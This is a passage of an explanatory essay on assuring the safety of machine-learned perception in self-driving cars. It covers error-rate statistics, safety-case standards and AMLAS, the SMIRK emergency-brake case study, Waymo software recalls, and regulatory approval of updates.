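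An average can also hide how harm is distributed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Philip Koopman argues that net failure rates leave out "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving or risk that shifts from one group of people to another.

### From the whole car to one perception module

A fleet's crash statistics cannot give the error rate of a camera network or any other single module, because they determine only the product of the module's miss rate and the rate at which the rest of the car fails to compensate. Suppose the network misses one hazard in 100, and the other sensors and software fail to compensate for one in every 10,000 of those misses. The car then crashes at one hazard in a million. The crash rate would be the same if the network missed one hazard in ten and the rest of the car failed to compensate for one miss in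 100,000.

Sorting crashes by type is of limited help. Waymo's smallest measured reduction in injury crashes, 48 percent, is for rear-end collisions. False alarms could contribute to these by causing needless braking, but other drivers also run into cars that brake for good reasons, and Waymo's figures don't separate the two. They also combine all software releases, although a retrained network is partly a new system.

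Evidence about a module has to come from its own decisions. Salako and Muhammad describe how to collect this evidence for a monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. Analysts log each decision and determine afterward whether it was right. When the monitor brakes the car, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so the analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

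Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. For two misses in n decisions, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is 6.3/n, which here is one miss per 7,900 decisions. But if only 500 of the decisions involved a real hazard, the monitor could be missing 1.3 percent of hazards. The bound also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they aren't. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes, many of them about the same few cars and pedestrians.

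The type of each failure matters too. If an assessor who has reached 95 percent confidence in the monitor learns of one failure of unknown type, enough further clean decisions will restore that confidence. If the assessor learns that the failure was a false alarm, even an unlimited number of clean decisions may not restore it. This is because the stated prior knowledge allows for the possibility that a good monitor fails only by missing hazards, in which case one false alarm proves that the monitor isn't good.

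The less detailed log therefore gives the assessor more confidence, which Salako and Muhammad warn can be dangerously optimistic. The assessor can avoid the dead end with evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes both kinds of error, false alarms and misses, but only records that count them separately can provide it.

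## The safety argument for a learned perception module

Showing that a perception module is safe requires more than a complete record of its false alarms and misses. Someone must also state how many errors of each kind are acceptable, on which roads and at what speed, and explain why the recorded driving resembles future driving. A safety case sets out these statements and how they connect, so that other people can look for the weak ones.

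### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used diagram format. The diagram also records the context in which a claim should hold and the assumptions behind it.

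A claim about Stanley's obstacle detector could have looked like this:

- Claim: the detector rarely marks clear ground as an obstacle.
- Context: desert roads like those of the 2004 race.
- Evidence: on separate test data, it marked 0.002 percent of the driven area.
- Argument: the race will resemble the test data, so the rate will be similar.
- Assumption: every laser measurement carries the right time stamp.

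On race day, stalls made the assumption fail 17 times. The claim was false during those stalls, even though the test result was still correct. If the team had written the assumption down, a reviewer might have asked what the car would do when the assumption failed.

### What the standards require of perception

Standards for road vehicles sort hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken cable or a crashed program. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because of insufficiencies in the specification or in the system's performance.

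| Standard | Current edition | What it covers | Example for a camera that has to recognize shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Malfunctions | The camera freezes and repeats an old image |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards without a fault | The software takes a dark rock for a shadow |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | The training images contain no low sun |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without supervision | Nobody has decided what the car does when mud covers the lens |

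Errors caused by shadows fall almost entirely under ISO 21448, because a camera that records a dark band on the road is working properly. Stanley's half-degree tilt errors would fall there too. The laser stalls belong under both ISO standards, because the interrupted data stream was a malfunction, but timestamping the data on arrival, which turned late data into phantom obstacles, was a design decision. Two teams each working through one standard could easily have missed the combination.

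ISO 21448 also separates hazardous scenarios that the developers know about from those they haven't discovered. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the process. For each known hazard, the developers look for the conditions that trigger it, then either accept the risk or change the system and test it again. They also search for unknown hazards and add any they find to the known ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown. Stanley's developers knew that a long shadow across the road could be hazardous, but they hadn't discovered the hazard posed by late laser data.

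The standard covers accidental confusions, such as a strip of sunlight that happens to look like a lane line, but excludes deliberate attacks, such as a strip that somebody has arranged to mislead a car.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) sets out requirements for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, says such a case must cover, for example, a mud-covered sensor, bad weather, a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, and the timing assumptions behind each response. The timing requirement would have applied directly to Stanley. UL describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to extend its lists of hazards.

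ISO/PAS 8800 adds steps specific to machine learning. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive requirements for the AI component from several sources, including the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the inputs the component may receive, and weaknesses found in operation. Much of the work then concerns data and tools, whereas the older standards concentrate on how engineers write and test code.

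*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes for granted the hardest step, which is converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the existing standards don't provide this conversion for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

ISO is revising two of these standards. It had a working draft of a new ISO 21448 in July 2026, and UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* describes the coming third edition of ISO 26262. In 2025, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving as a whole. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends using ISO/TS 5083 with UL 4600 because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for cars with higher levels of automation.

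### The six stages of AMLAS

The standards mostly let each company decide what evidence is enough. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is more specific. It divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument.

| Stage | What it must produce besides the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the learned component has to meet |
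| 2. Requirements | Measurable versions of those requirements, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data and reasons for them; separate data for development, internal testing and final verification; a log of how the data was made; results of checking it |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of its development and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | A log of the tests on data that played no part in development, and their results |
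| 6. Deployment | Results from testing the model inside the whole system, and a log of its wrong outputs |

A full case contains 34 documents. Eleven are inputs, including six templates for the arguments, and the stages produce the other 23. The data stage produces eight of those.

The second stage is difficult mostly because it requires turning an ordinary idea into something testable. In one AMLAS example, a car 50 meters from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this means that the rectangle it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole person.

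AMLAS covers only the learned component and records the correctness of the whole vehicle's safety requirements as an assumption. It concentrates on models that finish learning before they go into use. Stanley's camera software kept learning as the car drove, so nobody had tested the model it was using at the finish line. An assessor would have had to judge the learning procedure instead, including how it responds to a bad batch of labels.

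*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS focuses on development and doesn't fully explain how its arguments fit into a case for the whole system.

### A complete case for a simulated car

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians, and published the whole case along with the software and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. It works in five steps:

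1. Radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector compresses that part of the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then rejects the detection.
4. Hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
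5. The car brakes at full force.

The operational design domain is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane country roads with a top speed of 70 kilometers per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The day is clear and the sun is overhead, so long shadows never occur.

The team set separate limits for misses and false alarms. It rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake after a miss. A false alarm can cause needless full braking, which can also kill, and the driver can do nothing about it. This is one reason to allow far fewer false alarms than misses.

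The images show eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. No figure appears in more than one of the three datasets. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final verification, and the table gives their results.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognized within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
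| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The false positives here include pedestrians whom the network found but outlined badly, so they overstate how often the car would brake for nothing.

SMIRK's network alone exceeded the limit on false positives. The anomaly detector, a classifier that cancels alarms, fixed that by rejecting all the simple shapes. As expected of such a classifier, it also cancelled correct alarms, which raised the number of misses within 50 meters from 165 to 2,927.

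The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, and the road worker accounts for 92 percent of the extra misses. SMIRK had trained only on people in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the worker's outfit as unfamiliar. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8 percent of the images within 50 meters, which is above the 7 percent limit that SMIRK meets only on average. Borg and colleagues examine children as the most troublesome group but don't comment on the worker.

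SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one wrong rejection before braking begins could prevent braking altogether. Because rejections persist, the misses may come from a fairly small number of simulated crossings.

The last row of the table has a different problem, because the case gives two different limits for it. In the requirements section, 99 percent of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may fail. The results section uses a limit of 3 percent. The complete system failed on 2.3 percent of runs, which meets the second limit but not the first. One of the two numbers may be a slip, but the case lists the requirement as satisfied and doesn't mention the difference.

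In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the road worker. It avoided a collision in 23; in the other two, the pedestrians started only 15 and 20 meters ahead. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. The scenarios covered every pair of conditions but only 25 of 2,430 possible combinations.

Borg and colleagues admit many other gaps. The simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, so the model learned about non-pedestrian objects almost entirely from empty roads and cylinders. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within 10 meters. All the simple shapes had the same crude radar signature. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The documentation includes a warning never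 to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They took the 93 percent figure from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in their tests. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes the omission of this step.

Newer work covers more ambitious systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies Assurance 2.0, a stricter style of argument, to self-driving cars. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for models that combine vision, language and driving actions. SMIRK is still a good case study because outsiders can check its conclusions against its numbers.

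### A fragment of a case for a car like Stanley

Suppose a team adds a learned shadow classifier to a car with Stanley's sensors, so that it brakes less often for dark bands on the road. All the limits in this example are invented. The top claim could be:

*On dry desert roads in daylight, at up to 35 miles per hour and with no moving traffic, errors by the obstacle detector and the shadow classifier make the car hit an obstacle or leave the road at most once in 5,000 miles.*

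The team splits this allowance equally between missed obstacles and false alarms, allowing each one accident per 10,000 miles. If the car meets an obstacle in its path every 10 miles and every miss causes a crash, it may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. If one in 20 swerves around phantom obstacles takes the car off the road, it may make at most one such swerve per 500 miles. On a ledge like Beer Bottle Pass, where nearly every swerve could be fatal, the limit has to be one per 10,000 miles.

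| Claim | What Stanley's team had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its operational design domain | Race rules that excluded moving traffic; a route file with speed limits | Any stated limits on light or sun position |
| At most one phantom swerve per 500 miles | A false-alarm rate of 0.002% of the driven area; 418 miles without a catastrophic failure | Tests with late data; results for narrow roads |
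| At most one obstacle in 1,000 missed | Four clean runs of the qualifying course | A miss rate for each size of obstacle |
| The data covers the shadows the car will meet | Camera tests on flat and mountain roads | Results for sun and shade separately |
| The classifier can affect only speed | A camera map that had no influence on steering | How often the camera kept the speed up before a real obstacle |
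| A monitor detects stale sensor data | A program that restarted stalled sensors | A check for short gaps and late data |
| The fallback speed is safe | A lidar range of 22 meters, reliable at 25 mph | Published braking distances on loose ground |

On race day Stanley made four significant swerves in 132 miles, a rate about 15 times the limit in this example. For missed obstacles, the rule of three requires about 3,000 independent passes without a miss. A team could collect those in a few weeks with rocks and posts on a test track.

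#### Shadow data

Stanley started the race at 6:35 in the morning and finished early in the afternoon, so a useful domain has to include both low and high sun. If the team distinguishes four sun heights, three directions of travel relative to the sun, four road surfaces, and solid or broken shadows, there are 96 combinations. Testing every pair of conditions, as Borg and colleagues did, could take as few as 16 combinations, but the 80 untested ones might include a broken shadow on brown dirt with a low sun straight ahead.

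The data for each combination needs to include dark obstacles as well as shadows, because a classifier that labels everything dark as shadow would get a perfect score on images that contain only shadows. The team could also borrow SMIRK's requirement that the data include examples of known system failures. Here, that would mean images with dust on the lens, bad exposure, or labels from a lidar map shifted by pose error.

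#### The classifier's authority

The classifier is allowed to make the speed controller ignore a dark band, but not to remove anything from the lidar map. This restriction isn't enough to keep the car safe at 35 miles per hour, because if the classifier misclassified a dark boulder as a shadow, the lidar would detect the boulder too late for the car to stop.

The team could make the classifier harmless by letting it act only at 25 miles per hour or less, but it would then be useless, because the car is allowed to drive at that speed without it. The classifier helps only at speeds where its mistakes are dangerous. On Stanley, it could have saved at most about 12 minutes in a race of nearly seven hours. Writing the safety case might therefore lead the team to leave the classifier out. Stanley's builders made a similar decision when they disabled their shadow rule.

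#### The monitor and the fallback speed

Stanley already had a health monitor that limited the car to 10 miles per hour when it lost GPS. It needed a similar monitor for the laser data, to detect gaps of, say, a tenth of a second and treat a burst of sweeps after a gap as a backlog. Comparing time stamps with the clock would not have worked, because the late measurements had recent time stamps.

Discarding the late sweeps would have prevented phantom obstacles but left gaps in the map. According to Thrun and colleagues, Stanley's path planner treated unknown ground as drivable so that the car wouldn't swerve around puddles and other unmapped spots. If the monitor had discarded data without slowing the car, Stanley would have driven into those gaps at full speed.

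The car therefore has to brake as soon as the monitor detects a gap. At 25 miles per hour, it travels about 1 meter in a tenth of a second and needs another 16 meters to stop if it can brake at 4 meters per second squared. The total of about 17 meters is within the 22 meters that the lidar had already scanned. Without the monitor, the car would travel 12 of those 22 meters during a stall of 1.1 seconds and could not stop in the remaining 10.

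Braking through a stall of that length would slow the car to about 16 miles per hour. With a gentle return to speed, braking for all 17 stalls would have delayed Stanley by about 15 seconds at most, far less than its 11-minute lead over Sandstorm.

The fallback speed of 25 miles per hour depends on the same braking rate. If loose gravel reduces that rate to 3 meters per second squared, the safe speed drops to about 22 miles per hour, assuming a half-second reaction time. The safety case has to list the braking rate as an assumption, and the team has to measure it on the worst surface in the domain.

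### Objections and replies

Critics of safety cases point out that nobody can show a list of hazards is complete. ISO 21448 calls for an estimate of how often unknown hazards will occur, but the estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same.

Defenders reply that a system with limited authority doesn't need a complete list. If a simple check can stop the car whenever a tall object is ahead, it doesn't matter whether the neural network missed the object because of a shadow, glare or something nobody has thought of. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a check, which could only bring the car to a full stop. In the newer version, *Synergistic Simplex*, the check first sends the driving network the limit its plan would break and requests another plan. If the new plan fails too, the check takes over.

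Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends in a safe action if three conditions hold. The check must never approve an unsafe action. The car must start in a state from which a safe action is available, and that action must always lead to another such state. The check must also operate within its stated limits. The proof means that engineers don't need to predict how the network will fail, but the conditions can also fail for unknown reasons. Limited authority is still the best reply to this objection, because engineers can examine three conditions much more thoroughly than they can examine a neural network.

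Another criticism is that average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. SMIRK's average miss rate was 3.2 percent, but its miss rate for the road worker was more than 8 percent, and an emergency brake especially needs to detect people who work on roads. Defenders answer that a safety case can set limits for each group and condition, but this helps only with the groups somebody thought to list. Borg and colleagues reported results by sex, age, speed and distance, but not by clothing. The road worker's high miss rate showed up in their results for men only because he happened to be the one man in the verification data.

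The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to persuade. The definition that Hawkins and colleagues use calls for a "compelling" case, and the people who write it usually work for the organization that wants approval. They therefore have more reason to collect evidence that the system is safe than to look for evidence that it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

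Assurance 2.0 tries to counter this bias with defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false. The authors have to look for them, and each one stays in the case until somebody refutes it, changes the system or openly accepts the remaining risk. For a car like Stanley, the list could include:

- Late laser data may carry fresh time stamps. The team could replay a recorded drive with a half-second delay added.
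- The tuning data may contain too few rocks in the road. The team could place some on a track and count the misses.
- A dark rock and shaded dirt may have the same color. No test can refute this, so the classifier's authority has to stay limited.

The test for late data would have taken little work, because Stanley's software already included a program for replaying logs. It is unclear whether anyone would have thought of that defeater before the race. Authors who want their safety case approved can also fill the list with defeaters that are easy to rebut and leave out the damaging ones, so the method works best if somebody with no stake in the result adds to the list.

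Publishing the evidence helps for the same reason. SMIRK's safety case lists its requirements as met, but its tables also contain the counts for the road worker and the conflicting limits on repeated misses. If a company had published only the conclusion, outsiders could not have checked it.

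## Approving a fix after a failure

When a driving system fails on the road, its maker often installs new software before anyone outside the company has examined the evidence for it. In the United States, the best public record of such fixes is the recall report, which a manufacturer must file with NHTSA once it decides its product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so a recall doesn't require a trip to a garage.

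A company may even finish the update before it files the recall. One November 2026 recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that update almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

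The table covers six other recalls. It draws on Waymo's reports to NHTSA and, for the last row, on news coverage.

| Recall | Cars | Cause, as Waymo describes it | Change | Evidence that the change works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | Low "damage score" for the pole; no hard road edge on the map | New software and map | "Fully-validated"; no results |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | How the software detected barriers or responded to them | New software | "Significantly reduced the likelihood"; no figures |
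| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way | New software | "Successful validation"; no results |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | The car slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Limits on where and when cars drive | None given |
| Freeway construction, mid-2026 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, or failure to recognize the construction zone | New software and more remote help | None given |
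| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | "Unusual circumstances" | No freeway driving for now | Final fix not ready |

The field for the cause is blank in all five reports to NHTSA, so the causes in the table come from other parts of the form. The form has no field for test results.

### The pole, the gates and the chains

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash. The pole stood within the road with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface, the perception software gave the pole a low damage score, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

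The report doesn't define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car can drive over a paper bag but not a brick. If so, the software detected the pole but misjudged it, and a better sensor might not have helped.

The crash required all four conditions, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. Waymo added hard road edges to the map and changed how the software responds to poles. The first cars got the new software eight days after the crash. Using two separate remedies is good design, but the map helps only with mapped objects. The report says the map work would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications", which suggests the old map hadn't met them. However, *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a safety blog's analysis, says there was no mapping error.

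Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, an explanation broad enough to include nearly every step between sensing and braking.

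The dates in the report allow a rough check of the fix. Sixteen collisions in two years is about one every six or seven weeks. Waymo filed the report four and a half months after the last car got the new software, so the old rate would have produced about three more collisions in that time. The chance of having none at that rate was only 5 percent, so a period without collisions would be decent evidence of an improvement. The report lists no collisions in that period but doesn't state that there were none. The last one it lists happened while the update was still going out, and it doesn't specify which version that car was running.

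### Finding the cause

A fix for the wrong cause can pass every test its makers think of. A shadow classifier would have been such a fix for Stanley's tilt errors, because a team that blamed shadows would have tested it on shadows and probably gotten excellent results.

Replaying recorded data lets a team check its diagnosis before it builds a fix. The team takes a recording of the failure and removes only the suspected cause. If the failure still happens, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. The team then adds the suspected cause to a recording of an uneventful drive, which should produce the failure. In Stanley's case, brightening the shadows in the camera images would not have removed the phantom obstacles, but adding half a degree of pitch error to one of two lidar scans would have created new ones on clear road.

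For the utility pole, the four conditions give 16 combinations of true and false, and only one should end in a crash. If a simulated car crashed under any of the other 15, the list of conditions would be incomplete.

Waymo's freeway failures show how hard diagnosis can be. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had new operational measures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between traffic cones. The report gives the cause as the priority the software gave to avoiding other hazards "and/or" its failure to recognize the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and they need different repairs. Waymo's new software addressed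 both, and its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. The public record doesn't show whether these had a new cause or whether the June fix had only made the old failures rarer.

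### Test cases too close to the incident

Once a team has diagnosed a failure, it needs more examples than it has collected on the road. It can search its logs for similar scenes, stage them on a track or build them in a simulator. The easiest approach is to vary the incident, for example by using a thinner or darker pole. But every variant then keeps the features the team assumed were essential.

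Suppose that near-copies of the incident make up 10 percent of the failures the fix is meant to prevent. The fix prevents 99 percent of those and half of the rest. A test made up of near-copies gives a success rate of 99 percent, but on the road the rate is

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 55%

A chain across a driveway resembles a pole in an alley, since both are thin obstacles on otherwise drivable ground. Waymo's pole update covered poles and "pole-like permanent objects", which probably do not include chains. In this case, Waymo knew about the problem with chains and was already working on it.

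After its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, Waymo collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions", according to the company's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This is a sensible way to get real variety, but it could not have covered a failure on January 12, 2026, two months after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus and then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

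### What a change can break

The school-bus failures that led to the recall began with a regression, a fault that a new version introduces into something that used to work. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused the problem only after the release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

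The report doesn't explain why testing missed this. A release prepared over the summer holidays may have been tested on roads with few school buses, though recordings from the spring should have been available.

A fix can also cause a regression, especially if it changes the priority between two hazards. The school-bus fix makes the car more likely to stay put, so its tests need to include a fire engine whose path the car is blocking. The freeway fix gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, so its tests need to include debris or a stopped truck beside a row of cones. Retraining a neural network is harder to check, because it can slightly change the output for every scene, including scenes with no obvious connection to the incident.

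Total scores can hide new failures that a fix introduces. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new version in 80. The new version may have fixed 20 failures and added none, or fixed 60 and added 40. An approver should ask for a list of the scenes where only the new version fails, which takes almost no extra work to produce once both versions have run.

### How much old evidence carries over

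After every update, the developers have to decide how far the miles driven with the old version still count as evidence of safety. In an invented example, the old version drove 10 million miles without a serious failure. By the rule of three, that supports an upper bound of one failure per 3.3 million miles. The team replays its recordings through the new version and finds that it makes the same decisions on 98 percent of the miles. That agreement does not by itself justify counting 98 percent of the old miles as evidence for the new version.

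Now the new version drives 500,000 miles without a failure, 10,000 of them in the kinds of situation where its decisions differ from the old version's. In the worst case, all its failures occur in those situations. The upper bound there is 3/10,000 per mile, and since they make up 2 percent of all driving, the overall bound is

0.02 × 3 / 10,000 = 6 failures per million miles

or one per 167,000 miles. The 500,000 new miles would support exactly the same bound without any old evidence.

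The old miles are still useful because they show where to test. To claim a rate of one failure per 3.3 million miles again, the team needs 200,000 failure-free miles in the changed situations, since 0.02 × 3/200,000 is 0.3 failures per million miles. If the team can seek out those situations, that is a fiftieth of the original 10 million miles.

This argument holds only if the other 98 percent of driving is as safe as before. That is easy to defend for a hand-written rule with a clear trigger, because the rule does nothing when the trigger is absent. For a retrained network, the main evidence is the replay, which covers only situations the old cars encountered. The team also has to decide how large a difference in output counts as a change, and a generous tolerance will make almost everything look unchanged.

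The Bayesian method for carrying evidence from winter to summer driving could be adapted to software updates. But the assessor would need grounds to be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, as Waymo's engineers presumably were in August 2025.

### Staged releases and monitoring

Waymo sends out updates in stages. The school-bus fix took 12 days to reach every car, and the gate fix took seven weeks. Staging limits how many cars run a faulty version at first, but it reveals only fairly common faults. Waymo's whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so 5 percent of the cars drive about 200,000. A failure that occurs once per million miles has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in the first week of a stage of that size.

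Fleet size also matters. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 cars, a tenth as many as the latest recalls. If each car drives as much as before, a fault with the same rate per mile now appears about ten times as often. The company will notice it sooner, but the same delay in responding will do ten times the harm.

In the school-bus case, Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on September 22, 2025, even though it had not led to a citation. The fix took another eight weeks to reach every car. In the meantime, media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

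It is still unclear how well the fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now reviewing the remedy because most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo had finished installing it. That could be true even if the fix helped, because the fault was in wide use for only about two months beforehand. For example, if 40 percent of the incidents happened in those two months and 60 percent in eight months of school afterward, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60 percent. The repair would still be unsatisfactory, despite that improvement.

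Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but citations are a poor measure because a camera or a police officer has to catch the car, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

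### Who approves a change

The main approval systems differ most in whether anyone outside the company examines an update before it reaches the road.

| System | Safety case | Outside check before use | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Not required | None | The company releases them and must recall defects |
| European Union | Required in substance | National approval authority, with technical experts | The company reports relevant changes; the authority decides whether to test again |
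| United Kingdom | Depends on detailed regulations | Government | The government can change or withdraw an authorization |
| UN regulation, from January 2027 | Required | Approval authority; independent audit of safety management | Type-approval rules, plus monitoring in service |

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve software before release, but it can demand information afterward. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads before it had finished a fix, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the remedy. NHTSA also reminded the company that recall rules require eight quarterly status reports, but these reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, not how often the failure recurs.

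States can be stricter. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who pointed out that the latest incidents came after "corrective actions" for the ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. So California is requiring outside approval of this fix, but only because earlier fixes failed.

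In the EU, an authority in one member state examines a type of vehicle before sale, and the other states accept its approval. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 applies this system to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must submit its safety concept, analyses and test results, which together serve as a safety case. The authority audits the company's safety management and runs tests to confirm its claims. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents after approval. This oversight gives the authority a chance to catch a regression, but a slow review of an urgent fix would keep vehicles with the old fault on the road for longer.

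The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorize vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must answer for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the government must monitor how such vehicles perform. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the Act, recommended requiring a safety case, but the Act leaves the details to regulations. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

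On June 24, 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and covers cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States, but each country has to write it into its own law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

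Both texts require a safety case, and neither sets a pass mark for how safely a car must drive. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the technical regulation, then still a draft, avoided any single performance measure. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate similarly explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. Alvarez (2026), in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, adds that independent auditors must examine the safety management system and that manufacturers must prove that their simulations are credible.

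Negotiators are already working on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 proposal from the European Commission to require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This is sensible, since one bad update can put the same fault into thousands of cars. Another document lists testing whether a safety case is suitable among the matters that need more work, although the whole approach depends on this testing.

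### What an approver can certify

When only some of a system's failures are known, an approver can certify that a fix removes the diagnosed cause in replays and tests, that the failure rate is below a stated bound in the conditions tested, and that the company has a working process for finding and repairing faults. The approver can't certify that the failure won't happen again, because a different cause may produce the same result, as the remote assistant's wrong answer did in Austin.

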